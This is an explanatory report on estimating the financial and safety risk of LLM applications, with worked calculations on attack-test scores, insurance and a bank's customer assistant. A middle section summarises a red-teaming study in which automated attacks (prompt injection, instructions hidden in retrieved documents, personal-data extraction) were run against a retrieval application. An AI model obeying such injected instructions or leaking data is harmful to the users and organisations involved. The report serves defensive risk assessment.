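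The averages are calculated here from Lakera's scores. Model 1 looks safer with equal weights, but Model 2 looks safer if the first category gets more than about 68% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. A chatbot that reads only its users' messages has little exposure to hidden instructions, so its owner might reasonably prefer Model 2. An email assistant's owner would prefer Model 1, so no single set of weights suits both.

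Averaging can also undo the judgement that tiers are meant to capture. Suppose a bank scores eight factors like the OCC's from 1 (little concern) to 4 (serious concern) and averages them:

| Factor | Simple payment agent | LLM that drafts internal reports |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing it | 4 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 4 | 1 |
| Permissions | 3 | 2 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 4 |
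| Difficulty of explaining the output | 1 | 4 |
| Dependence on outside suppliers | 1 | 4 |
| Links with other systems | 1 | 4 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2.6** |

The drafting tool is rated slightly riskier than an agent that can send money without approval, the reverse of what the OCC's example suggests. The payment agent's low scores for explanation and suppliers don't reduce the cost of a wrong payment. The bank could avoid this by adding a rule that no average can override, such as one that puts every system that moves money without approval in one of the top two tiers.

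Lakera's announcement contains no evidence that models with higher scores cause more incidents or larger losses. Lakera has a commercial interest in the results, because high scores make its products look necessary. The scores may still be right, but a buyer should ask for the attacks, the number of attempts and the grading rule, and try a sample of the attacks on its own application.

Lakera's index is meant for comparing models. Every model faces the same kinds of attack under the same conditions, so the index is a better basis for comparison than success rates from separate studies. The score can help a company choose between two models or notice that an update has weakened one of them, though the separate category scores are more useful for this than a total.

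### Simulating losses in money

Measuring harm in money solves the problem of how to weight different failures, because it puts a leaked file and a rude reply on the same scale. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) shows how to convert attack test results into an amount of money, and it gives enough figures to check the calculation by hand.

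Researchers built a small application that searches documents and answers questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The documents were 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. Garak, an automated tool, attacked the application in five ways. It tried to extract personal data, hid instructions in retrieved text, injected instructions into the prompt, tried to make the model repeat strings of text, and used another model to write new attacks.

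The researchers ran the same attacks on four versions of the application: one without protection and three with one control each. *Access control* stopped the search from reaching the personal data. *Redaction* removed names and numbers from the retrieved text before it reached the model. *Output filtering*, which used Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, checked replies against a set of rules.

The first step turns the count of successful attacks into a probability. If $s$ of $n$ attacks succeed, Moulton and colleagues use

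$$P(\text{success})=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that an attack will succeed as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), assuming no prior opinion about that probability. All 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, so the estimate is 51/52, or 98%. With access control none succeeded, so the estimate is 1/52, or 1.9%, rather than zero, which would mean the attack can never work.

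The second step assigns each kind of attack a lowest, a most likely and a highest loss. These values define a triangular distribution, in which the likelihood of a loss rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one and then falls linearly to the highest. For personal data, the three values are $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. The average of a triangular distribution is the average of its three values, here $185,000.

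The third step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which imitates the same event many times with random numbers. In each of 10,000 runs, the computer randomly determines whether the attack succeeds and, if it does, draws a loss from the triangle. The average loss over all the runs is the expected loss.

| Attack | Successes, no controls | Successes, access control | Assumed loss: lowest / most likely / highest | Expected loss, no controls | Expected loss, access control |
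|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting personal data | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | $5,000 / $50,000 / $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 |
| Instructions in retrieved text | 160 of 160 | 18 of 160 | $1,000 / $20,000 / $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 | $1,000 / $10,000 / $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 |
| Repeated strings | 138 of 180 | 146 of 180 | $100 / $1,000 / $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 |
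| Attacks written by a model | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 | $500 / $5,000 / $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 |
| **Total** | | | | **$313,712** | **$18,966** |

The averages can be calculated without the simulation. Multiplying 51/52 by $185,000 gives $181,442, within 0.2% of the simulated figure, and doing the same for all five attacks gives a total within $100 of the published one. The simulation is useful for showing how the losses are spread. From the same inputs, the chance that an attempt to extract personal data costs more than $250,000 is about 27% without controls and 0.5% with access control. A company that couldn't survive such a loss would care more about that drop than about the average.

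The last step compares the saving with the price of the control:

$$\text{return on control}=\frac{\text{expected loss without it}-\text{expected loss with it}}{\text{cost of the control}}$$

The return on access control is $(313{,}712-18{,}966)/30{,}000$, or about 9.8, so each dollar spent appears to save almost ten dollars. The return is about 6 for redaction and 0.05 for output filtering.

Only the counts of successful attacks were measured. Moulton and colleagues assumed the rest:

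- **The loss ranges.** They say that they based these on IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. That report put the average breach at $4.88 million, nearly ten times the highest loss in the table. The simulation can never produce a larger loss than the highest value somebody typed in, so it can't reveal a catastrophe that its users didn't think of.
- **The cost of each control.** They set it at $30,000 for all three so that differences in return would reflect only differences in protection. Access control saves 1.64 times as much as redaction, so it would have the lower return if it cost more than 1.64 times as much.
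- **The number of attacks.** The losses are for one attack of each kind, but the $30,000 is a yearly cost. The return of 9.8 is therefore correct only if each attack happens once a year.

Whether access control is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. It pays for itself if the set of five attacks occurs more than once in about ten years. Each dollar spent saves only 49 cents at one set every 20 years, but $98 at ten sets a year. The test does not show which of these rates is more realistic.

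The measured part also has limitations. Moulton and colleagues imitated access control by making the personal data unreachable for everyone. A real system would have to let authorised staff in, and an attacker might use one of their accounts. The calculation also includes no cost for the questions that the application can no longer answer, so switching the application off would score very well as a control. Hiding documents stopped all 500 attempts to inject instructions into the prompt, which is surprising because it shouldn't by itself stop a model from obeying an attacker. Anyone relying on that result should first read some of the replies.

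Small samples make loss estimates look more precise than they are. The estimated loss from model-written attacks is $1,240 higher with access control, only because one more of the 25 attempts succeeded. Laplace's rule has a similar effect when no attack succeeds. The remaining $3,157 loss for personal data reflects the size of the test more than the strength of the control. With 5,000 failed attempts instead of 50, the same formula would have given about $37.

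A company also can't add up the returns on several controls measured separately. The savings from access control and redaction would total $474,033, more than the entire loss of $313,712, because both prevent the same leaks of personal data. Once access control is in place, a second control can save at most $18,966 per set of attacks, which wouldn't justify spending another $30,000 a year if there is only one set a year. Testers need to measure the second control with the first already running.

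Moulton and colleagues checked that their procedure was reproducible, but they didn't compare its estimates with real losses. Although the dollar estimates may be mostly guesswork, the guesses are visible. A reader who disagrees with the loss range can change it and see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a grade of "high". Some conclusions also hold under large changes in the assumptions. Output filtering barely changed the number of successful attacks, so in this set-up it would be a poor investment at almost any plausible loss. The ranking of the controls is therefore better supported than any of the dollar amounts.

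### Asking experts what a benchmark score implies

Moulton and colleagues could count attacks on their own application, but some harms can't be tested directly. A developer who wants to know how much a new model would help criminals attack hospitals, for example, can measure only how well it solves hacking puzzles. In such cases, *expert elicitation* uses structured human judgement to estimate the risk.

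To turn benchmark results into risk estimates, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the French nonprofit SaferAI, ran a pilot study described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They gave experts information from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and asked them to estimate probabilities in a model of a cyberattack. A larger study by SaferAI and co-authors, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), presents nine such risk models. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

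The human estimates in the larger study came from a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The researchers also had LLMs act as experts. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

An invented attack shows how the steps combine. A criminal must get an employee to open a file, take control of a server, and collect a ransom. Without AI, an expert puts the chances at 50%, 40% and 20%, each assuming that the previous step worked. The whole attack succeeds with probability

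$$0.5\times0.4\times0.2=4\%$$

The expert raises the chances to 60%, 60% and 35% after being told that a model can solve the harder tasks in the benchmark. Their product is then 12.6%, about three times the earlier figure.

Modest disagreements grow quickly in such a chain. A second expert might agree about attacks without AI but put each of the three figures with AI a third lower, which would give a result of 3.7%. The first expert would conclude that the model triples the risk and the second that it doesn't increase it, even though their estimates differ by at most 20 percentage points on any step.

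The result also depends on how researchers combine the experts' answers. If five experts put a probability at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% but the average is 13.6%, mainly because of the one expert who said 50%. An organisation that receives a single number from such an exercise should ask how many experts took part, how far apart their answers were, and how the researchers combined them. A wide spread is useful to know about because it shows which step most needs better evidence.

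Murray and colleagues think the method is promising but needs improvement. The main doubt is whether experts can estimate risk well from a benchmark score. Competition puzzles have a known solution and no defenders watching, and experts may simply assume that a better score means more danger. The estimates also become less useful once the best models solve nearly every task, because their scores are then almost the same. Using LLMs in place of experts doesn't remove these doubts, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

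Supporters can reply that people who decide whether to release a model already make these judgements, only less openly. Writing the judgements down lets others check them. Researchers can also ask experts questions with known answers, such as how many attacks of a certain type succeeded last year, and give more weight to those who do well. The answers test an expert's judgement about the present, but they are weaker evidence of how well the expert can predict the effects of a model that nobody has used yet.

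Companies can use the technique for less dramatic risks. A test might show that the maintenance assistant gives a wrong torque value in 1% of replies, but not how often a wrong torque causes a leak. Five experienced engineers could estimate that, first separately and then after comparing their reasons. Their question is easier to answer than SaferAI's because they have seen bolts fail.

### Insurance

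An insurer has to turn the same uncertain evidence into a price, and loses money if the price is too low. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{premium}=\frac{\text{expected claims}+\text{margin for uncertainty}}{1-\text{share for expenses and profit}}$$

Suppose an insurer expects an application to cause €20,000 of claims a year, adds €10,000 because it is unsure of that figure, and needs 25% of the premium for expenses and profit. The premium is then $30{,}000/0.75=€40{,}000$.

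Test results can affect both terms in the numerator. A lower failure rate reduces the expected claims, and a larger test reduces the uncertainty. The insurer may also limit what it will pay, require certain controls, or exclude AI from the policy.

Some insurers have chosen to exclude generative AI from their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove it from general liability cover. Because the clauses are optional, a company can't tell whether it is insured without reading its own policy. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover.

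Other policies use test results directly. In 2025 the insurance firm Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The company gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Cover of this kind needs one test at the start to set the baseline and another after a loss. With 200 questions in each test, the 95% Wilson intervals would be about 91% to 97% and 79% to 89%, so a fall that large would be clear, but a fall from 95% to 92% would not.

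Such a policy covers deterioration, which isn't the same as risk. If the chatbot's accuracy stays at 95% and one of the expected errors costs €1 million, the policy doesn't cover the loss, because accuracy hasn't fallen.

The greatest difficulty for insurers is the lack of past claims. If claims arrive independently, the uncertainty in their number is roughly the square root of the count. An insurer that has seen ten claims can be 95% confident only that the underlying number is between about 5 and 18. Actuaries have a traditional standard for relying fully on a group's own claims, which is to be within 5% of the true frequency with 90% confidence. The number of claims that this takes is

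$$n=\left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2\approx1{,}082$$

Even that covers only how often claims occur, and claims also vary in size. By the time there are enough claims to analyze, the models behind the old ones may no longer be in use.

Lawsuit counts are a poor basis for estimating an application's risk. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the Gallagher Re and MIT report. Like other incident counts, this figure doesn't account for how often the systems were used, and many of the cases may concern matters, such as copyright, that have little to do with an application's accuracy.

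Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing €100,000 because of an AI error, their insurer expects €1 million of claims a year. If the errors are independent, claims in most years will be within about €600,000 of that. But if all 1,000 companies use the same LLM and a faulty update would affect them all, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and €100 million in the hundredth. The expected loss is the same in both cases, and testing any one application would give the same result.

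A refusal to insure may therefore reflect the insurer's other customers more than the application. Premiums are also an imperfect measure of risk, because they depend partly on competition and on how much new business the insurer wants. Even so, an insurer has a stronger reason than most to estimate risk accurately. It loses customers if its estimate is too high and money if it is too low, whereas a security vendor gains when a risk looks large and a software vendor gains when it looks small. A company that gets a quotation should ask which test results would lower it, to learn what evidence the insurer will risk its own money on.

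## A worked calculation for one use case

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts, fees and disputed payments, and wants to know how much the assistant's errors cost in a year. All the bank's figures are invented, although published studies give some idea of which values are plausible.

The bank's assistant answers 1.2 million questions a year. It can look up a customer's account but can't move money. Before testing, the bank defined an answer as materially wrong if a customer who followed it could lose money, miss a deadline or give up a right. Staff drew 1,000 questions at random from real traffic, graded the answers and found 20 materially wrong. That is an error rate of 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

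### The central estimate

The expected yearly loss is the product of four factors:

$$\text{loss}=\text{questions}\times\text{error rate}\times\text{share of errors acted on}\times\text{mean cost}$$

The bank assumes that customers act on 10% of wrong answers, at an average cost of $40 each time. The assistant gives 24,000 wrong answers a year, so customers act on 2,400 of them and the loss is $96,000. That is $4 per wrong answer, or 8 cents per question.

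The $40 includes customers' losses as well as the bank's. If a customer pays a fee that the assistant said didn't apply, and never complains, the bank loses nothing, but the customer has still lost money because of the assistant's output. That loss is therefore part of the model risk.

The mean cost also has to be averaged over only the errors that customers act on. Suppose half of the wrong answers would cost $60 each and customers act on 15% of them, while the other half would cost $20 each and customers act on 5%. Customers still act on 10% of wrong answers overall, but the mean cost of those errors is $50, so the yearly loss is $120,000.

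### The two factors that the test didn't measure

The bank has tested only the error rate. It can count the questions in its logs, but the 10% and the $40 are guesses, so it tries a range for each.

It uses values from 2% to 30% for the share acted on. Surveys and experiments suggest that even 30% may be too low for some kinds of question. *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, asked 630 people who had used AI while choosing a financial product what they did next. Between 14% and 25%, depending on the product, said they followed the AI's suggestion, and 62% to 80% said they compared it with other sources. These figures are self-reported and cover good advice as well as bad.

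Experiments with wrong advice have found higher figures. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with an LLM that always argued for the wrong answer. The LLM persuaded them 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% when they didn't. A bank customer is closer to the second group, because they may not learn that a quoted fee was wrong until they are charged. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people's final answers matched ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases.

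These participants only had to choose an answer, whereas a customer has to do something that costs money. Many people who believe a wrong answer about a fee will never incur that fee. The share of customers who act on a wrong answer should therefore be lower than the share who are persuaded by it, but none of these studies shows how much lower.

The bank tries values from $15 to $200 for the mean cost. The cost of one mistake can vary a lot. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms, and its *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience* describes two customers whose bank sent their statements to the wrong address. A neighbour returned one customer's statements to her unopened. The other customer's father opened the statements and told the family about his son's finances. This caused an argument, and the son would probably get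 a higher award. Awards range from an apology or less than £100 to more than £5,000 in the most extreme cases.

Complaints also cost money to handle. Since April 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged firms £680 (about $880 at $1.30 to the pound) for most cases, including many that the firm wins. If one in 22 of the errors that customers act on led to an ombudsman case, the fee alone would account for the $40.

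A bank could estimate the mean cost of an error from its own complaint records. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar estimate for wrong medical diagnoses. It multiplies the average cost of a malpractice lawsuit, about $500,000, by the probability that an error leads to one, and gets about $1,000 per error, which implies one lawsuit for every 500 errors. This leaves out harm to patients who never sue, just as counting only complaints would leave out losses that a bank's customers don't report.

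### Combining the ranges

| Factor | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1.3% | 2% | 3.1% | 2.4 | Test of 1,000 questions |
| Share acted on | 2% | 10% | 30% | 15 | Judgement |
| Mean cost | $15 | $40 | $200 | 13 | Judgement |
| **Yearly loss** | **$4,700** | **$96,000** | **$2.2 million** | **about 480** | |

Only the error rate has a confidence level, and the other two ranges are the bank's opinion, so the range from $4,700 to $2.2 million is not a 95% interval. The three factors are also unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, unless something links them. But the true loss could fall outside the range if the bank's opinions are wrong. For example, if 48% of errors were acted on, the upper end would be $3.6 million.

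A narrower range requires more assumptions. Suppose that all three ranges are 95% intervals, that the factors are independent, and that each follows a log-normal distribution, in which doubling a value is as likely as halving it. The spreads then combine through their logarithms:

$$\ln(\text{combined spread})=\sqrt{(\ln 2.4)^2+(\ln 15)^2+(\ln 13.3)^2}\approx3.85$$

The interval now runs from roughly $15,000 to $700,000, so the upper end is about 47 times the lower one. The error rate contributes only about 5% of the sum under the square root, so almost all of the uncertainty about the loss comes from the factors the bank didn't test.

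Published estimates can look much more precise. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) puts the yearly cost of failure at $24.5 million to $26.5 million for a telecoms company that handles 10 million customer service transactions with conventional automation. Only the smallest of the three recurring costs is given as a range, and the total leaves out rare data breaches. The paper presents its figures as projections and analyses their uncertainty separately, but a reader who saw only the total could easily mistake it for a measurement.

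The interval for the bank's error rate also assumes that the graders made no mistakes. If they wrongly failed 1% of the good answers, the true error rate is about 1%, below the bottom of the interval, and the central loss is about $48,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) confirms that false alarms matter most when failures are rare, so a second person should regrade the 20 failures.

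### Severe failures

The bank counts severe failures separately, such as revealing another customer's account details or telling a customer to trust a fraudster, because an average of $40 can't represent them. A disclosure can also do harm without the customer acting on it, so the 10% doesn't apply to disclosures.

The test found no severe failures in 1,000 questions. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 3,600 severe failures a year. If each cost $25,000, the annual loss would be $90 million. The test can't rule out a loss of that size, though nobody should expect one.

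Severe failures would matter even at a much lower rate. Ten a year would cost $250,000, more than twice the central estimate for ordinary errors, yet a random test of 1,000 questions would have less than a 1% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that there is fewer than one a year, the bank would need to test about 3.6 million answers and find no severe failures. That is three years of traffic, and grading it at two minutes per answer would take 120,000 hours.

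The bank therefore needs other evidence about severe failures. It can check the assistant's code to confirm that a search can return only the logged-in customer's account. That check covers disclosures from the account system, but it doesn't stop the assistant from giving dangerous advice about a fraudster.

### One wrong document

The calculation so far has treated errors as independent. If they were, and the true error rate were exactly 2%, the yearly number of wrong answers would vary by chance by only about 300 either side of 24,000.

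Suppose the bank raises a card fee a month after the test and nobody updates the document the assistant searches. If 5% of questions concern that fee and the assistant quotes the old one every time, it will give 60,000 wrong answers in a year. That is two and a half times the original estimate and above the roughly 37,000 at the top of its interval. At the same share and cost, the bank would lose $240,000 from these answers alone.

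The test couldn't have detected this error because the document was correct at the time. The loss depends on how soon somebody notices, and each month of delay adds 5,000 wrong answers. Once the bank knows about one of them, it may have to investigate, find out which other users were affected and put the harm right, according to Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*. Wrong answers can also reach people who never used the assistant. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device, and the rule spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company's correction reached users.

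If the bank thinks there is a 10% chance each year of such an error lasting all year, it could add $24,000 to the expected loss. It should still list the error separately, because the extra loss in such a year would be $240,000.

### Comparing three responses

The bank can run more tests, have staff check some answers, or narrow what the assistant does. In the test, 100 of the 1,000 questions were about fees and disputes, and the assistant made 10 of its 20 errors on them. Suppose that when customers act on an error, it costs an average of $60 if it is about fees or disputes and $20 otherwise.

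| Response | What changes | Yearly loss from ordinary errors | Cost of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | $96,000 | None |
| Test 3,000 more questions | Only the interval for the error rate, from 1.3%–3.1% to about 1.6%–2.5% | $96,000 | $3,000 |
| Staff check fee and dispute answers | Error rate after checking falls to 1.4%; mean cost falls to about $31 | $52,800 | $60,000 |
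| The assistant stops answering fee and dispute questions | Questions fall to 1.08 million, error rate to 1.1% and mean cost to $20 | $24,000 | $60,000 |

**More tests** don't reduce the loss, and after 1,000 questions they don't reduce the uncertainty much either. They reduce it more when the first test is small. *Portfolio-aware scenario transfer of reserve movements* (2026), a study of insurance data, checked 100 records and found 96 right, 2 wrong and 2 that couldn't be settled from the source documents. The 95% interval for the error rate ran from 0.4% to 6.4%, a 16-fold range. A bank with a test that small would be as uncertain about its error rate as about the share acted on. A bank that has tested 1,000 questions is far less uncertain about its error rate, and testing another 3,000 would only narrow the full range of losses to between $5,800 and $1.8 million.

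The bank would do better to spend its testing budget on measuring the share of wrong answers that customers act on. At an error rate of 2%, it would need to read about 10,000 answers to find 200 wrong ones, which would cost $10,000 at two minutes each and $30 an hour. It could then check its records to see what those customers did before it corrected the mistake. If customers had acted on 20 of the 200, the interval for the share would be about 7% to 15%. Together with the better estimate of the error rate, this would cut the ratio between the highest and lowest loss from about 480 to 40. The bank could also run an experiment with volunteers, so that it would not have to wait for real errors. In 2025, an FCA research note described a pilot that compared a chatbot's guidance on cash savings with a web page of questions and answers, partly to explore how firms could study the effects of LLMs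 on customers.

**A human check** lowers the error rate that customers experience. The table assumes that staff spend a minute on each of 120,000 answers, notice 75% of the errors and correct 80% of those, so they remove 60%. Noticing and correcting need separate estimates because an error that somebody notices may still reach the customer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in the US food aid programme and separates the two steps. With AI-only review, raising the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met their error target from 17 to 21, even though the AI was no better at finding errors.

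Staff may remove fewer than the assumed 60% of errors. In PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-written drafts of replies to 18 patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them failed to fix the errors adequately, according to a summary by epocrates. If the bank's staff removed only 30% of errors, the check would still cost $60,000 but save $21,600 instead of $43,200.

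Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The layout of the information may matter too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who checked an AI agent's work from a detailed list of its steps missed small errors with large effects.

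Other evidence supports human checks. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the LLM's responses, and identified most hallucinations when they supervised it. Doctors working with the LLM also made fewer errors overall. Studies of doctors can't predict how well bank staff will do with a minute per answer, so the bank should plant some errors and count how many its staff catch. It should also give them a separate source for fees, because staff who check against the outdated document will approve all 60,000 wrong answers.

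**A narrower use** changes three factors at once. The table assumes that the assistant shows customers the official fee table or a dispute form instead of writing an answer, that customers read the fee table correctly, and that one in ten customers then phones the bank, at $5 a call. Showing the official fee table would prevent the wrong card fee from spreading, as long as that table is right. The bank could also remove the assistant's access to accounts, which would stop it from disclosing their contents and do more to prevent severe failures than any affordable number of tests.

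On the central estimates, narrowing the use saves $12,000 a year more than it costs, while the human check costs more than it saves. Narrowing the use pays for itself if wrong answers about fees or disputes cost more than $5 each on average, including those nobody acts on. The human check pays for itself only if they cost more than $8.33 each. The central estimate is $6, but the bank's ranges for the share of wrong answers that people act on, and for the mean cost of those, allow anything from 30 cents to $60. Either measure could therefore save far more or far less than it costs, and a better estimate of the error rate wouldn't show which.

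### The model risk statement

A statement of model risk needs expiry conditions. If the share of questions about fees and disputes doubled to 20%, for example, the expected loss would rise from $96,000 to about $165,000. Two precautions that the Federal Reserve recommends for conventional models also make sense here: monitoring for changes in products, clients, data and market conditions, and considering limits on a model's use when validation is incomplete. The bank's statement could read as follows:

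| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Use case | The assistant answers retail customers' questions about accounts, fees and disputes. It can read the customer's account but can't move money. |
| Estimated loss | $96,000 a year from ordinary errors, including customers' losses. |
| Range | $4,700 to $2.2 million, with every factor at its low or high end. This is not a 95% interval. |
| Test evidence | 20 materially wrong answers to 1,000 questions from real traffic: 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. |
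| Assumptions | Volume stays at 1.2 million questions a year, the mix of questions stays the same, the graders were right, and errors are independent. |
| Untested factors | The share of errors that customers act on (2% to 30%) and their mean cost ($15 to $200). Both ranges are judgements. |
| Severe failures | Not included in the estimate. The test found none, which still allows about 3,600 a year at 95% confidence. |
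| Shared causes | Not included. One wrong fee document could produce 5,000 wrong answers a month. |
| Attacks | Not tested. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the model, its instructions or its permissions change; if the bank changes its fees or adds a product; if fee and dispute questions exceed 15% of traffic; if a monthly sample of 200 answers contains more than ten errors; or after any severe failure. |
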